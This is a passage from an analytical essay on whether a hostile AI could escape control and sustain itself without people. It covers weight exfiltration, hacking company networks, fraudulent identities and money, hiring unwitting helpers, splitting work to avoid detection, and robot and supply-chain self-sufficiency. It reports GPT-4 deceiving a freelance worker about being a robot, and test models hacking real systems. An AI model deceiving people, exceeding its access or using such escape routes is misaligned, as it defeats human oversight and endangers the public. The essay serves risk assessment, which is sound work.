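If chips rent for $3 an hour each, sixteen would cost the AI $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. A company could easily afford that, especially since the same chips can handle many conversations at once, but an AI with no money could not.

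It would also have to get its files out. At 100 megabytes a second, copying 671 gigabytes takes less than two hours. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most closely protected models. At a limit of one megabyte a second, the copying would take almost eight days, giving security staff much more time to notice.

Black and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of these steps separately in *RepliBench* (2025). The best models of early 2025 could set up rented servers and copy a model's files out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies of themselves running reliably. Models have improved greatly since then, so they may now be better at keeping copies running. The improvement may help less with identity checks, which may require a face or a passport.

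### Breaking into a company network

Instead of renting computers, an AI could take over someone else's. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) measures how well models can do this on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find.

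OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

Twelve successes out of twelve do not prove that the model would always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of the same perfect record, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. But the conditions of the test matter more than the number of runs:

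- **Safeguards.** AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what the public can do with them. This is less reassuring about a hostile AI, which would not refuse its own plans, although separate programs that monitor its activity might still stop it.
- **Defenders.** Nobody was defending the network during the test. In a real company, staff would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical attack and disconnect machines. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends testing models against active defenders for this reason.
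- **Starting access.** A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Yet by late September nobody had observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the new abilities, and software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate.

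Breaking into a computer system is also easier than staying there unnoticed. A large model would keep expensive chips busy around the clock, and their owner would probably notice slower work or a higher bill. An intruder that only wanted to steal information or money could leave before anyone looked.

### Money and a legal name

Banks have to verify who their customers are and, when the customer is a company, usually who owns it. They also watch for unusual payments. No country recognises an AI as a legal person, so an AI could not open a bank account in its own name. It would need a stolen or invented identity, or a person willing to lend their own.

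People do get past such checks. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at 309 American companies under stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to what they thought were the workers' homes, and Chapman kept many of the laptops running in her house. This shows that companies will employ and pay people they have never met. But the scheme needed someone to keep the laptops at home, and investigators found Chapman's house. In 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

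An AI could apply for far more bank accounts than a human fraudster could. If each application had a 2% chance of passing an identity check, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But banks look for repeated patterns, so the failed applications could easily lead them to any that passed.

Anyone can hold cryptocurrency without an identity check, but most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment. Hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, and the FBI blamed North Korea within a week. About a month after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that almost 89% of the money was still traceable but only about 3.5% was frozen. Stolen money is therefore much easier to trace than to recover. An AI running in a rented data centre would be more vulnerable than North Korea, which can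 ignore arrest warrants, because the data centre's owner could shut it down.

Earning money honestly would attract less attention, but it also usually requires a legal name. The betting site Kalshi verifies its customers' identities, so the AI that reportedly turned $35 into $2 million there needed a person to hold the account.

### Two shops and a café

Several companies have let AI systems run small businesses, with people providing the money and the legal name. *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the AI into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, and at one point it promised to deliver orders in person, which it could not do.

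A second phase used better models and tools, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate the AI and that it still ran into legal problems. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

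Andon Labs, the AI safety company that worked with Anthropic on the shop, has since tried larger businesses. It gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, Luna wrote that it made most daily decisions without human input but consulted a board when stuck.

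In August 2026 Luna, the AI manager of a San Francisco shop, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of its own attendance policy, which it had forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reported that the shop had no customers during a September visit and was losing money fast.

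Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the food and receive instructions through a messaging app. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at everyday stock control. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and failed to order bread on some days. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that they would probably explode.

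By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that was setup costs, but the business had not recovered by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed the repeated orders on Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Mona forgets older orders once they fall outside it. Better record-keeping might fix that, so the repeated orders are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not run a second café with a human manager for comparison. But the results count against the idea that present systems could easily support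 themselves. The café's sales up to 12 May would have covered about five days' rent for the 16 chips at $48 an hour, even if it had paid nothing for food or wages.

The trials also did not test the identity problem. Luna chose its employees, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). A doubtful landlord or job applicant could check that a real company was behind the AI. An AI acting in secret would have to invent such a company or take over an existing one.

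### People and robots for hire

Short jobs require less trust than a lease or a salary. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* describes a website, opened in February 2026, that lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks and pays the workers in cryptocurrency. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention detected that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. Advertisements on the site offered $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington.

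More than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February, with just over 11,000 jobs available, or about 47 people per job, according to a *WIRED* count cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. But signing up did not always lead to completed or paid work. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that a $40 parcel collection attracted 30 applicants and remained undone. A reporter who looked for work on the site for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

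Those results come from the site's first weeks. RentAHuman says on its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it now supports longer projects, including a laundromat managed by AI, and uses them to learn how agents hire people and recover from mistakes. The company gives no figures for completed jobs. An AI could also use ordinary freelance sites, couriers and contractors, which are much larger and more reliable, if it could pay them.

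Robots could do some physical work without human help. Yudkowsky and Soares think that software now limits robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently intelligent AI could get more out of existing robots by taking control of them. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026) reports that in a November 2026 trial in Shanghai, six humanoid robots ran a convenience store for 24 hours and completed 1,730 tasks, or about one task per robot every five minutes. Two of the six failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and stock-taking, and the robots had difficulty with unexpected situations. Better software might solve these problems, but an AI that seized the robots would still need somebody to repair them.

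### Helpers who do not know the purpose

The baristas in Stockholm work for a manager they know is an AI, but other people who help an AI may not know they are doing so. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a test in which the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had poor eyesight, and the worker provided the answer with no way to know what it was for. Researchers operated the freelancing website on the model's behalf, so the test did not show that GPT-4 could have done this alone.

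People can even help with a killing without knowing it. In 2017 two women smeared poison on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought they were making a prank video, and prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. Investigators could reconstruct the plot from the traces it left, including camera footage of the attack, and police arrested the women within days. But by then Kim was dead and the main suspects had left the country.

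A larger project gives people more chances to notice something. Dividing it into smaller jobs makes each job look more innocent, but also increases the number of people who might become suspicious. Suppose a project consists of ten jobs, each with an independent 5% chance that someone works out the plan and reports it. The chance that the project stays secret is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the AI splits the work into 100 jobs and the risk falls to 0.2% each, that chance rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. If the risk falls only to 1% each, it drops to about 37%. Splitting the work into ten times as many jobs therefore helps only if the risk per job falls to less than about a tenth of what it was.

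The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that people can work on a large project without knowing its purpose. Most of the tens of thousands of people who worked at its uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making. But they worked for a government that could control the site, censor the press and explain the secrecy as a wartime necessity. Soviet spies still got in. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb.

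An AI that built its own factories or data centres would leave traces too, even if none of its workers suspected anything. A 100-megawatt data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid and thousands of chips from a few suppliers. Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images and public permits. But this evidence shows only that someone is building a data centre, not what will run in it. A hostile AI that used its developer's existing data centres would leave far less to find, because outsiders already expect those buildings to be there.

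## What people still do to keep AI running

A hostile AI that hid in its developer's data centre would still need electricity, cooling and somebody to replace broken parts. These depend on the AI supply chain, which is everything that keeps AI running, from mines and chip factories to power plants, transport and repair. People work at every stage. Whether AI could manage without these workers depends on how long the existing machinery would last if they stopped work, and on how soon robots could do their jobs.

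### What self-sufficiency requires

In January 2026 Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a more concrete milestone than AGI, a term she thinks is too easy to water down. A self-sufficient AI could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Her definition covers chips, power plants and robots as well as software.

To meet it, AI systems would have to keep the power on and repair or replace whatever wore out. They would also have to grow. More efficient code would let them fit more copies onto the same chips for a while, but eventually they would need to mine materials, make new chips and build new power stations. Over centuries they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive rare disasters, such as geomagnetic storms that disable power grids.

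AI could know how to do all this work and still depend on people to do it. If the people running a power station died, for example, AI might not be able to build the robots needed to replace them before the power failed. Cotra doubts that such a gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, because companies there automate whatever they can. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

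A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes degrees of independence. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce anything at all without people, "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing all the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Suppose people and AI together make 100 chips a day, and people alone could make 40. The AI would reach adequacy if it could make even one chip a day alone, parity if it could make more than 40, and supremacy if it could make more than 100. If it could make 41, losing the people would still cut output by more than half.

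Machines are not yet adequate in farming. Cotra thinks harvests would fall by well over 90% without machines, but without farmers the machines would stand idle and there would be no harvest. Machines have already reached supremacy in chess.

To be self-sufficient, AI needs only adequacy, but it needs it at every stage of the supply chain, with enough output left over for growth. Cotra expects AI to reach adequacy in AI research within a couple of years and supremacy about three years later. She expects mining, chipmaking and power generation to follow, mainly as companies use AI more widely and build enough machines for it to operate.

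### From the quartz mine to the chip factory

One of the narrowest points in the supply chain is Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina with exceptionally pure quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into crucibles, the pots in which they melt silicon for chips. The mining company Sibelco digs the quartz from two deposits and refines it in four plants.

Few people seem to do this work. The Quartz Corp, another company in the town, cut only 20 to 30 jobs when it closed a plant there. But their knowledge is hard to replace. After Hurricane Helene hit the area in 2024, the geologist Yinan Wang told the news outlet Hunterbrook that the refining process was a closely guarded secret, and that building a refinery elsewhere would take several months even if someone found equally good quartz. Wang feared that all chip production might stop within six months.

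That did not happen. Sibelco restarted production a little over ten days after the storm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens*. Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, expected no significant disruption because it had enough in stock. If the quartz workers disappeared for good, chip production could probably continue for months, but stocks would eventually run out.

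Chips, cables and power lines also need copper and many other metals. At some mines, self-driving trucks now carry the ore, but they still need mechanics. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 self-driving trucks in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China, though the total includes trucks that have the equipment and still use drivers. Automation is also uneven. Ten of the almost 300 mines with automated or remotely operated equipment have 30% of it, according to Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*.

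Transport outside the mines is at a similar stage. Driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities, but the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) says that cars that can drive themselves everywhere are not in sight.

In chip factories, machines already carry silicon wafers between tools, and they print and etch the circuits. People maintain the tools, adjust their settings and work out why a batch has failed. There is no public figure for how many of these workers factories could lose before production stopped.

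If the chip factories closed, the number of working AI chips would fall slowly. AI Impacts puts the working life of an AI chip at about five to seven years. According to 80,000 Hours, the number of AI chips produced doubles roughly every year, so about half of all the chips ever made are less than a year old and three quarters are less than two. If each chip lasts six years, three quarters of them would still work four years after the last factory closed, as long as they had electricity and people or machines maintained the equipment around them.

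### Electricity and repairs

Electricity would fail much sooner. Popular Science's *Without humans, what would happen to Earth?* points out that gas and coal plants need a steady supply of fuel. Nuclear plants hold more fuel but need working cooling systems. *What happens to Earth without humans*, from the news site Quartz, estimates that reactors would start to overheat dangerously within one to two weeks of the last operator leaving. Most telecommunications sites have batteries for only four to eight hours, according to Practical Engineering (2022). Data centres often have their own generators, but these stop when their fuel runs out. If everyone vanished without warning, most large data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks.

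A small site could last far longer. The 16 chips that a model such as DeepSeek-V3 needs would draw roughly 20 kilowatts with cooling. A 400-watt solar panel produces about 80 watts on average over a year, so the site would need 250 panels, plus batteries for the night. A one-gigawatt data centre would need 12.5 million panels. A complete set of spare chips could extend the small site's life from about six years to twelve. An AI that prepared in advance could therefore keep running for years after human supplies stopped, until its last chips failed.

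People also do most of the work of expanding the power supply. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that a new data centre can be running in a year, while the energy infrastructure for it could take a decade.

Data centres take a great deal of manual work. One of 250,000 square feet can require about 1,500 skilled tradespeople, according to PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy*. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists skilled labour as a fourth limit on American AI, alongside chips, money and power.

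Once a data centre is running, software can handle many faults. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta reported that staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software restarted the work on other chips. But the broken chips still need to be repaired, or the supply of spares would shrink.

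Power equipment wears out too. A large data centre's demand can rise and fall by half a city's consumption every few seconds, and Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) describes how these swings damage the machinery. The swings are worst during training, when all the chips work in unison, so an AI that stopped training new models could make its equipment last longer.

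### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, is the fullest argument about when machines could take over all this work. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years at less than 10%. His median forecast is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that self-sufficient AI will never happen.

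Lee's main reason is that machines take much longer to spread through the physical world than people expect. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but they still haven't. Lee suspects that repairs, human supervision and thin profits held them back. Waymo has driverless cars that work, but it will need years to build enough of them and get permission to use them. Once somebody has a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects that producing 100 million to a billion cheap, easily repaired ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

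Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate physical work and software at the same time, and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also says it's possible that AI could instead invent microscopic or biological machines and hardly need robots. Lee thinks inventing them might take decades.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive alone, including self-repair, spare parts, energy supply and self-replication. It concludes that developing all of them without human help would probably take more than a century. This estimate deserves little weight because it comes from asking early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to rate the difficulty of each technology. In one of two runs, Gemini rated the task easiest in space with no human help, contrary to the general pattern. Yamakawa also warns against trusting the predictions.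 The list is more useful than the estimate because it includes tasks that are easy to overlook, such as diagnosing faults and protecting equipment from weather and animals.

### Hands and breakdowns

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful very quickly.

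Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack the sensors to record the information that human dexterity depends on, so robots cannot learn from it. Robots might be able to use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lasers to make up for the weaknesses of their cameras.

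Robots may also need less dexterity than people have, at least in workplaces that somebody can redesign. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so fairly simple machinery can do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. Factories could also attach tools directly to a robot's arm. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

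Reliability is harder to work around. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries. Lee imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. If its owner replaced the robot each time instead of repairing it, keeping one at work would take 52 robots a year, and keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion, nearly 60 times the number of cars the world produces in a year.

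Whether robots could keep themselves running without people depends less on how often they break than on how much work each repair takes. Suppose each robot works for a week between breakdowns, and fixing it, including making the new part, takes another robot one day. Repairs then use a seventh of all robot labour, which a robot workforce could sustain. But if each repair takes more than a week of robot labour, the robots break faster than they can fix one another.

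Manufacturers publish little about either quantity. Lee's week is hypothetical, and the Shanghai shop trial, in which six robots worked for 24 hours, was too short to test it. Sales figures are also poor evidence of reliability, because most buyers do not yet depend on the robots for hard work. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total.

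TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a very different breakdown, with more than 70% going to industrial and commercial uses. The two counts may use different categories, since a robot rented out to dance at a shopping centre could count as either entertainment or commerce.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Even robots with perfect hands would need to know how to do the work. Much of the work in the supply chain relies on tacit knowledge, which workers use but have not written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. AI Impacts adds that engineers pass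 on much of this knowledge through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it.

Cotra replies that companies will have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge before anything happens to the workers, because TSMC cannot make chips as fast as AI companies want them. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it could read the manuals, do a new job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

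Lee questions whether automation would be that profitable. He guesses that chip factories have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that people remain mainly because machines break in unexpected ways. Replacing those people would save their wages but might not make a factory run much faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that American chip factories struggle to find trained staff, so automation could make it easier to build new factories. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but thinks the scarce expertise may be the kind that is hard to write down.

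The incentive is weaker for the thousands of obscure parts and materials that chip factories buy. Perhaps nobody will bother to train an AI just to make a particular valve or cleaning fluid. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, just as a single language model learned to write essays, answer history questions and program.

Her argument depends on AI getting much better at learning from experience, which it still does badly. Practice is also slower in the physical world than in software, where mistakes show up in seconds. A chip takes months to pass through a factory, so an AI that needed 20 attempts to correct a process could spend years on it unless it ran many attempts at once. People who already knew the answer would save it most of that time, so tacit knowledge would be a much bigger obstacle after a sudden loss of all humans than during gradual automation.

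### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects most automation to stop just short of replacing people. For a typical factory task, a simple machine bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid robot and can do nearly all of the work. The owner hires a person to bring it boxes of parts and fix it when it jams. Machines could end up doing 95% to 99% of each job across the whole economy, and people would still be indispensable.

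Binder draws a more optimistic conclusion from similar numbers. If people must do one task in 20, he argues, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. At Lee's 1%, it could grow 100-fold. Binder thinks somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

His point holds for an economy that still has people in it, but not for an AI that has lost them all. If a mine cannot operate without the 1% of the work that people do, it produces nothing once they are gone. Automation could therefore make AI enormously productive while leaving it short of what Cotra calls adequacy.

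Cotra considers a weaker milestone more useful for policy than complete automation. At that point, people with no special training could wear cameras and earpieces while an AI told them what to do, so the AI would supply the expertise and people only the physical labor. Lee thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

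Cotra finds it plausible that, with millions of robots working, a few thousand people could do the tasks the robots can't. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because those tasks are spread all over the world. Someone climbing a telephone pole in one country can't also clear a blocked machine at a mine in Chile.

A rough calculation supports Lee's point about geography. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 mines, factories, substations and other sites, and each needs two people on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so each post requires 4.2 people. The total is

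100,000 × 2 × 4.2 = 840,000 people,

even if robots do nearly everything. To get down to a few thousand, an AI would have to concentrate production at far fewer sites or leave most of them unstaffed.

Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it running, and Lee agrees. Nobody has counted them, and the total would depend on the method. For example, data centres use around 2% of the world's electricity. Counting everyone who works in electricity would include too many people, but counting only 2% of them would include too few, because a power station that served 2% as many customers would still need more than 2% of its staff.

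Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track each year how many people are needed to keep AI running. Going from 30 million people to 3,000 would take just over 13 halvings. She thinks the danger changes once the number is in the thousands or hundreds, because a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough to do the work.

### How fast robot numbers could grow

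Cotra suggests extrapolating robot production once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. If a factory system makes *P* robots in its first year and doubles its output every year, the total after *n* years is *P*(2ⁿ − 1). Starting from 10,000 a year, the total reaches 100 million, the low end of Lee's range, when

*n* = log₂(10,001) ≈ 13.3 years.

Production of humanoid robots has already passed 10,000 a year. Fortune (2026) gives an estimate of more than 13,000 shipped in 2025, and *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, puts that year's production at about 16,000. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 for 2026. TechNode reports projections of 60,000 for 2026 and 500,000 by 2030, which imply slower growth of about 70% a year after 2026.

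| Output in the first year | Growth | Time to a total of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Doubles every year | 13.3 years |
| 10,000 a year at the start | Doubles every six months | 7.1 years |
| 50,000 | Doubles every year | 11 years |
| 60,000 | Reaches 500,000 in the fifth year and keeps growing at that rate | 13.3 years |

If the first year is 2026, the last two rows end in late 2036 and in 2039. So for Cotra's ten-year forecast to hold, growth must be a little faster than annual doubling, unless fewer than 100 million humanoids would be enough. Recent growth has been faster than that. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were about four times those of a year earlier, equivalent to doubling every six months. But Counterpoint Research's forecast implies only about 28,000 robots in the second half of the year, up from 22,000 in the first, while TechNode's implies that the number will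 more than double, from 19,100 to about 40,900.

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. They also found that the first parts to run out would be precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A typical humanoid uses six reducers of one type, and the world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gears per robot.

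80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, might produce 100 million to a billion robots a year. But at six gear reducers per robot, even 100 million robots would need 600 million reducers, 200 times current production. Manufacturers can build more gear factories, which are much simpler than chip factories, but that takes time too. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more in the West.

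Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output were 10 million in 2031 and doubled annually, the total built would pass 100 million in 2034. If it started at 1.5 million, the total would pass 100 million in early 2037. The number of robot bodies therefore does not rule out Cotra's forecast, but it leaves little time for the robots to become capable and reliable. The estimates assume that people run the factories. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 workers, not counting those who build the plants.

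Besides humanoids, a self-sufficient AI would use automated trucks, cranes, excavators and robotic arms. Factories already install about 570,000 robotic arms a year. Lee still treats humanoids as the best warning sign, because a machine that can replace a person without any change to the workplace could take over the last 1% of many jobs. He and Cotra both say they would revise their forecasts if robot numbers, costs and repairability changed much faster or slower than they expect.

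### An economy that builds its own workers

If robots could do every job, including building robots, their numbers could grow without more human labour. Binder estimates how fast this "industrial explosion" could go, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore and electricity, and the power company buys turbines and cables. Binder replaced human labour with robots and chips, and calculated how quickly the system could reproduce everything it uses.

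He finds that output could double about once a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, doubling would take 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because new factories need new workers. 80,000 Hours reports a lower estimate from an Epoch AI model, in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 would raise growth to 30% a year, doubling output every 2.6 years.

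Robots would also be a good investment. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that replaces work costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous use. Even a robot that broke down every week would save about $5,000 in labor between breakdowns, so owners would keep it if repairs cost much less than that.

Raw materials are unlikely to stop such growth early, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing the rest much. Researchers at Forethought, whose work 80,000 Hours summarises, expect energy to run short before materials do, but they calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as energy-efficient as the human body.

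Growth would start much more slowly than these figures suggest. Binder estimates that if AGI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would take a few years to reach tens of millions. During that time, factories might employ more people than before. Binder also assumes AI can do all the physical work as well as people can, so his calculation shows how fast robots could multiply after mastering the last 1%, but not when they will master it.

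## Whether new technology could replace human labour quickly

Building hundreds of millions of robots would take years even if every robot worked perfectly. A superintelligence might avoid most of that work by designing microscopic machines that copied themselves from common materials, as bacteria do. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹² grams, and some kinds divide every 20 minutes when food is plentiful. To grow from one cell to a tonne, a population must multiply by 10¹⁸, which takes

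log₂(10¹⁸) ≈ 60 doublings,

or 20 hours. Robots that doubled in number every year would need 60 years for the same growth. No real colony keeps up this pace for long, because it runs out of food. But even a machine that took a whole day to copy itself would need only two months, if something kept it supplied.

### From Drexler to Cotra's second path

The engineer Eric Drexler was the first champion of this idea. In his 1991 thesis, he proposed shrinking a factory's belts, gears and robotic arms to the scale of molecules to assemble products one molecule at a time. A group of researchers called the Nanofactory Collaboration later tried to develop such a machine. Their *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a device, possibly small enough for a desk, that would turn electricity and a simple gas such as propane into large objects with every atom in its planned place. The group hoped that these objects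 could include another nanofactory.

Yudkowsky made the idea part of the case that AI is dangerous. In a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin", he imagined an AI that orders custom biological molecules online and gets an unsuspecting person to combine them. The molecules form a crude factory, which builds tougher machines that run on sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at once. He called this a lower bound, because he expected a real superintelligence to think of something better. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are less specific, suggesting that an AI might need no robots, only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab".

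In her debate with Lee, Cotra describes how AI could develop machines that do people's jobs, which is a different ability from killing people. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in laboratory research until they have small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. This is the second path to self-sufficient AI in her forecast, and she finds it hard to give it a very low probability. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such technology, though perhaps not for decades. He notes that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, yet engineers are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch and fly as efficiently as a real one. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree mainly about how quickly a far-smarter-than-human system could invent radically new technology.

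### What bacteria show

Bacteria prove that self-copying machinery can exist. They consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and some kinds need little more than sunlight, air, water and traces of minerals. Self-copying cells can also build big, complicated things. A tree grows into a strong structure without a factory, and the human brain, which is a computer, grows from a single cell.

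Evolution needed billions of years of trial and error to produce living things, so their existence doesn't show that anyone could design a new kind. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow independently in a laboratory. Their first attempts to design it from existing knowledge failed. They succeeded by removing genes from a living species and seeing what survived. They still did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did. A superintelligence might understand cells much better, but it would start from the same incomplete data.

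Bacteria can copy themselves, but they don't make chips or power cables. Companies have used genetically altered bacteria to produce insulin since the early 1980s, so people can already redirect some of a cell's machinery to useful work. Replacing the AI supply chain would be a far bigger step. The AI would need tiny machines that could either make electronics or grow a new kind of computer.

Some proposed machines would be far better than living cells, and *grey goo is unlikely* gives engineering reasons to doubt them. For example, most 3D printers melt the material they print with, but a microscopic printer couldn't keep one part hot and the next part cool. The time heat takes to spread grows with the square of the distance, so heat crosses a millimetre of water in roughly seven seconds but a thousandth of a millimetre in roughly seven millionths of a second. Scarce materials are another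 obstacle. A shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made largely of something rarer would run short even sooner.

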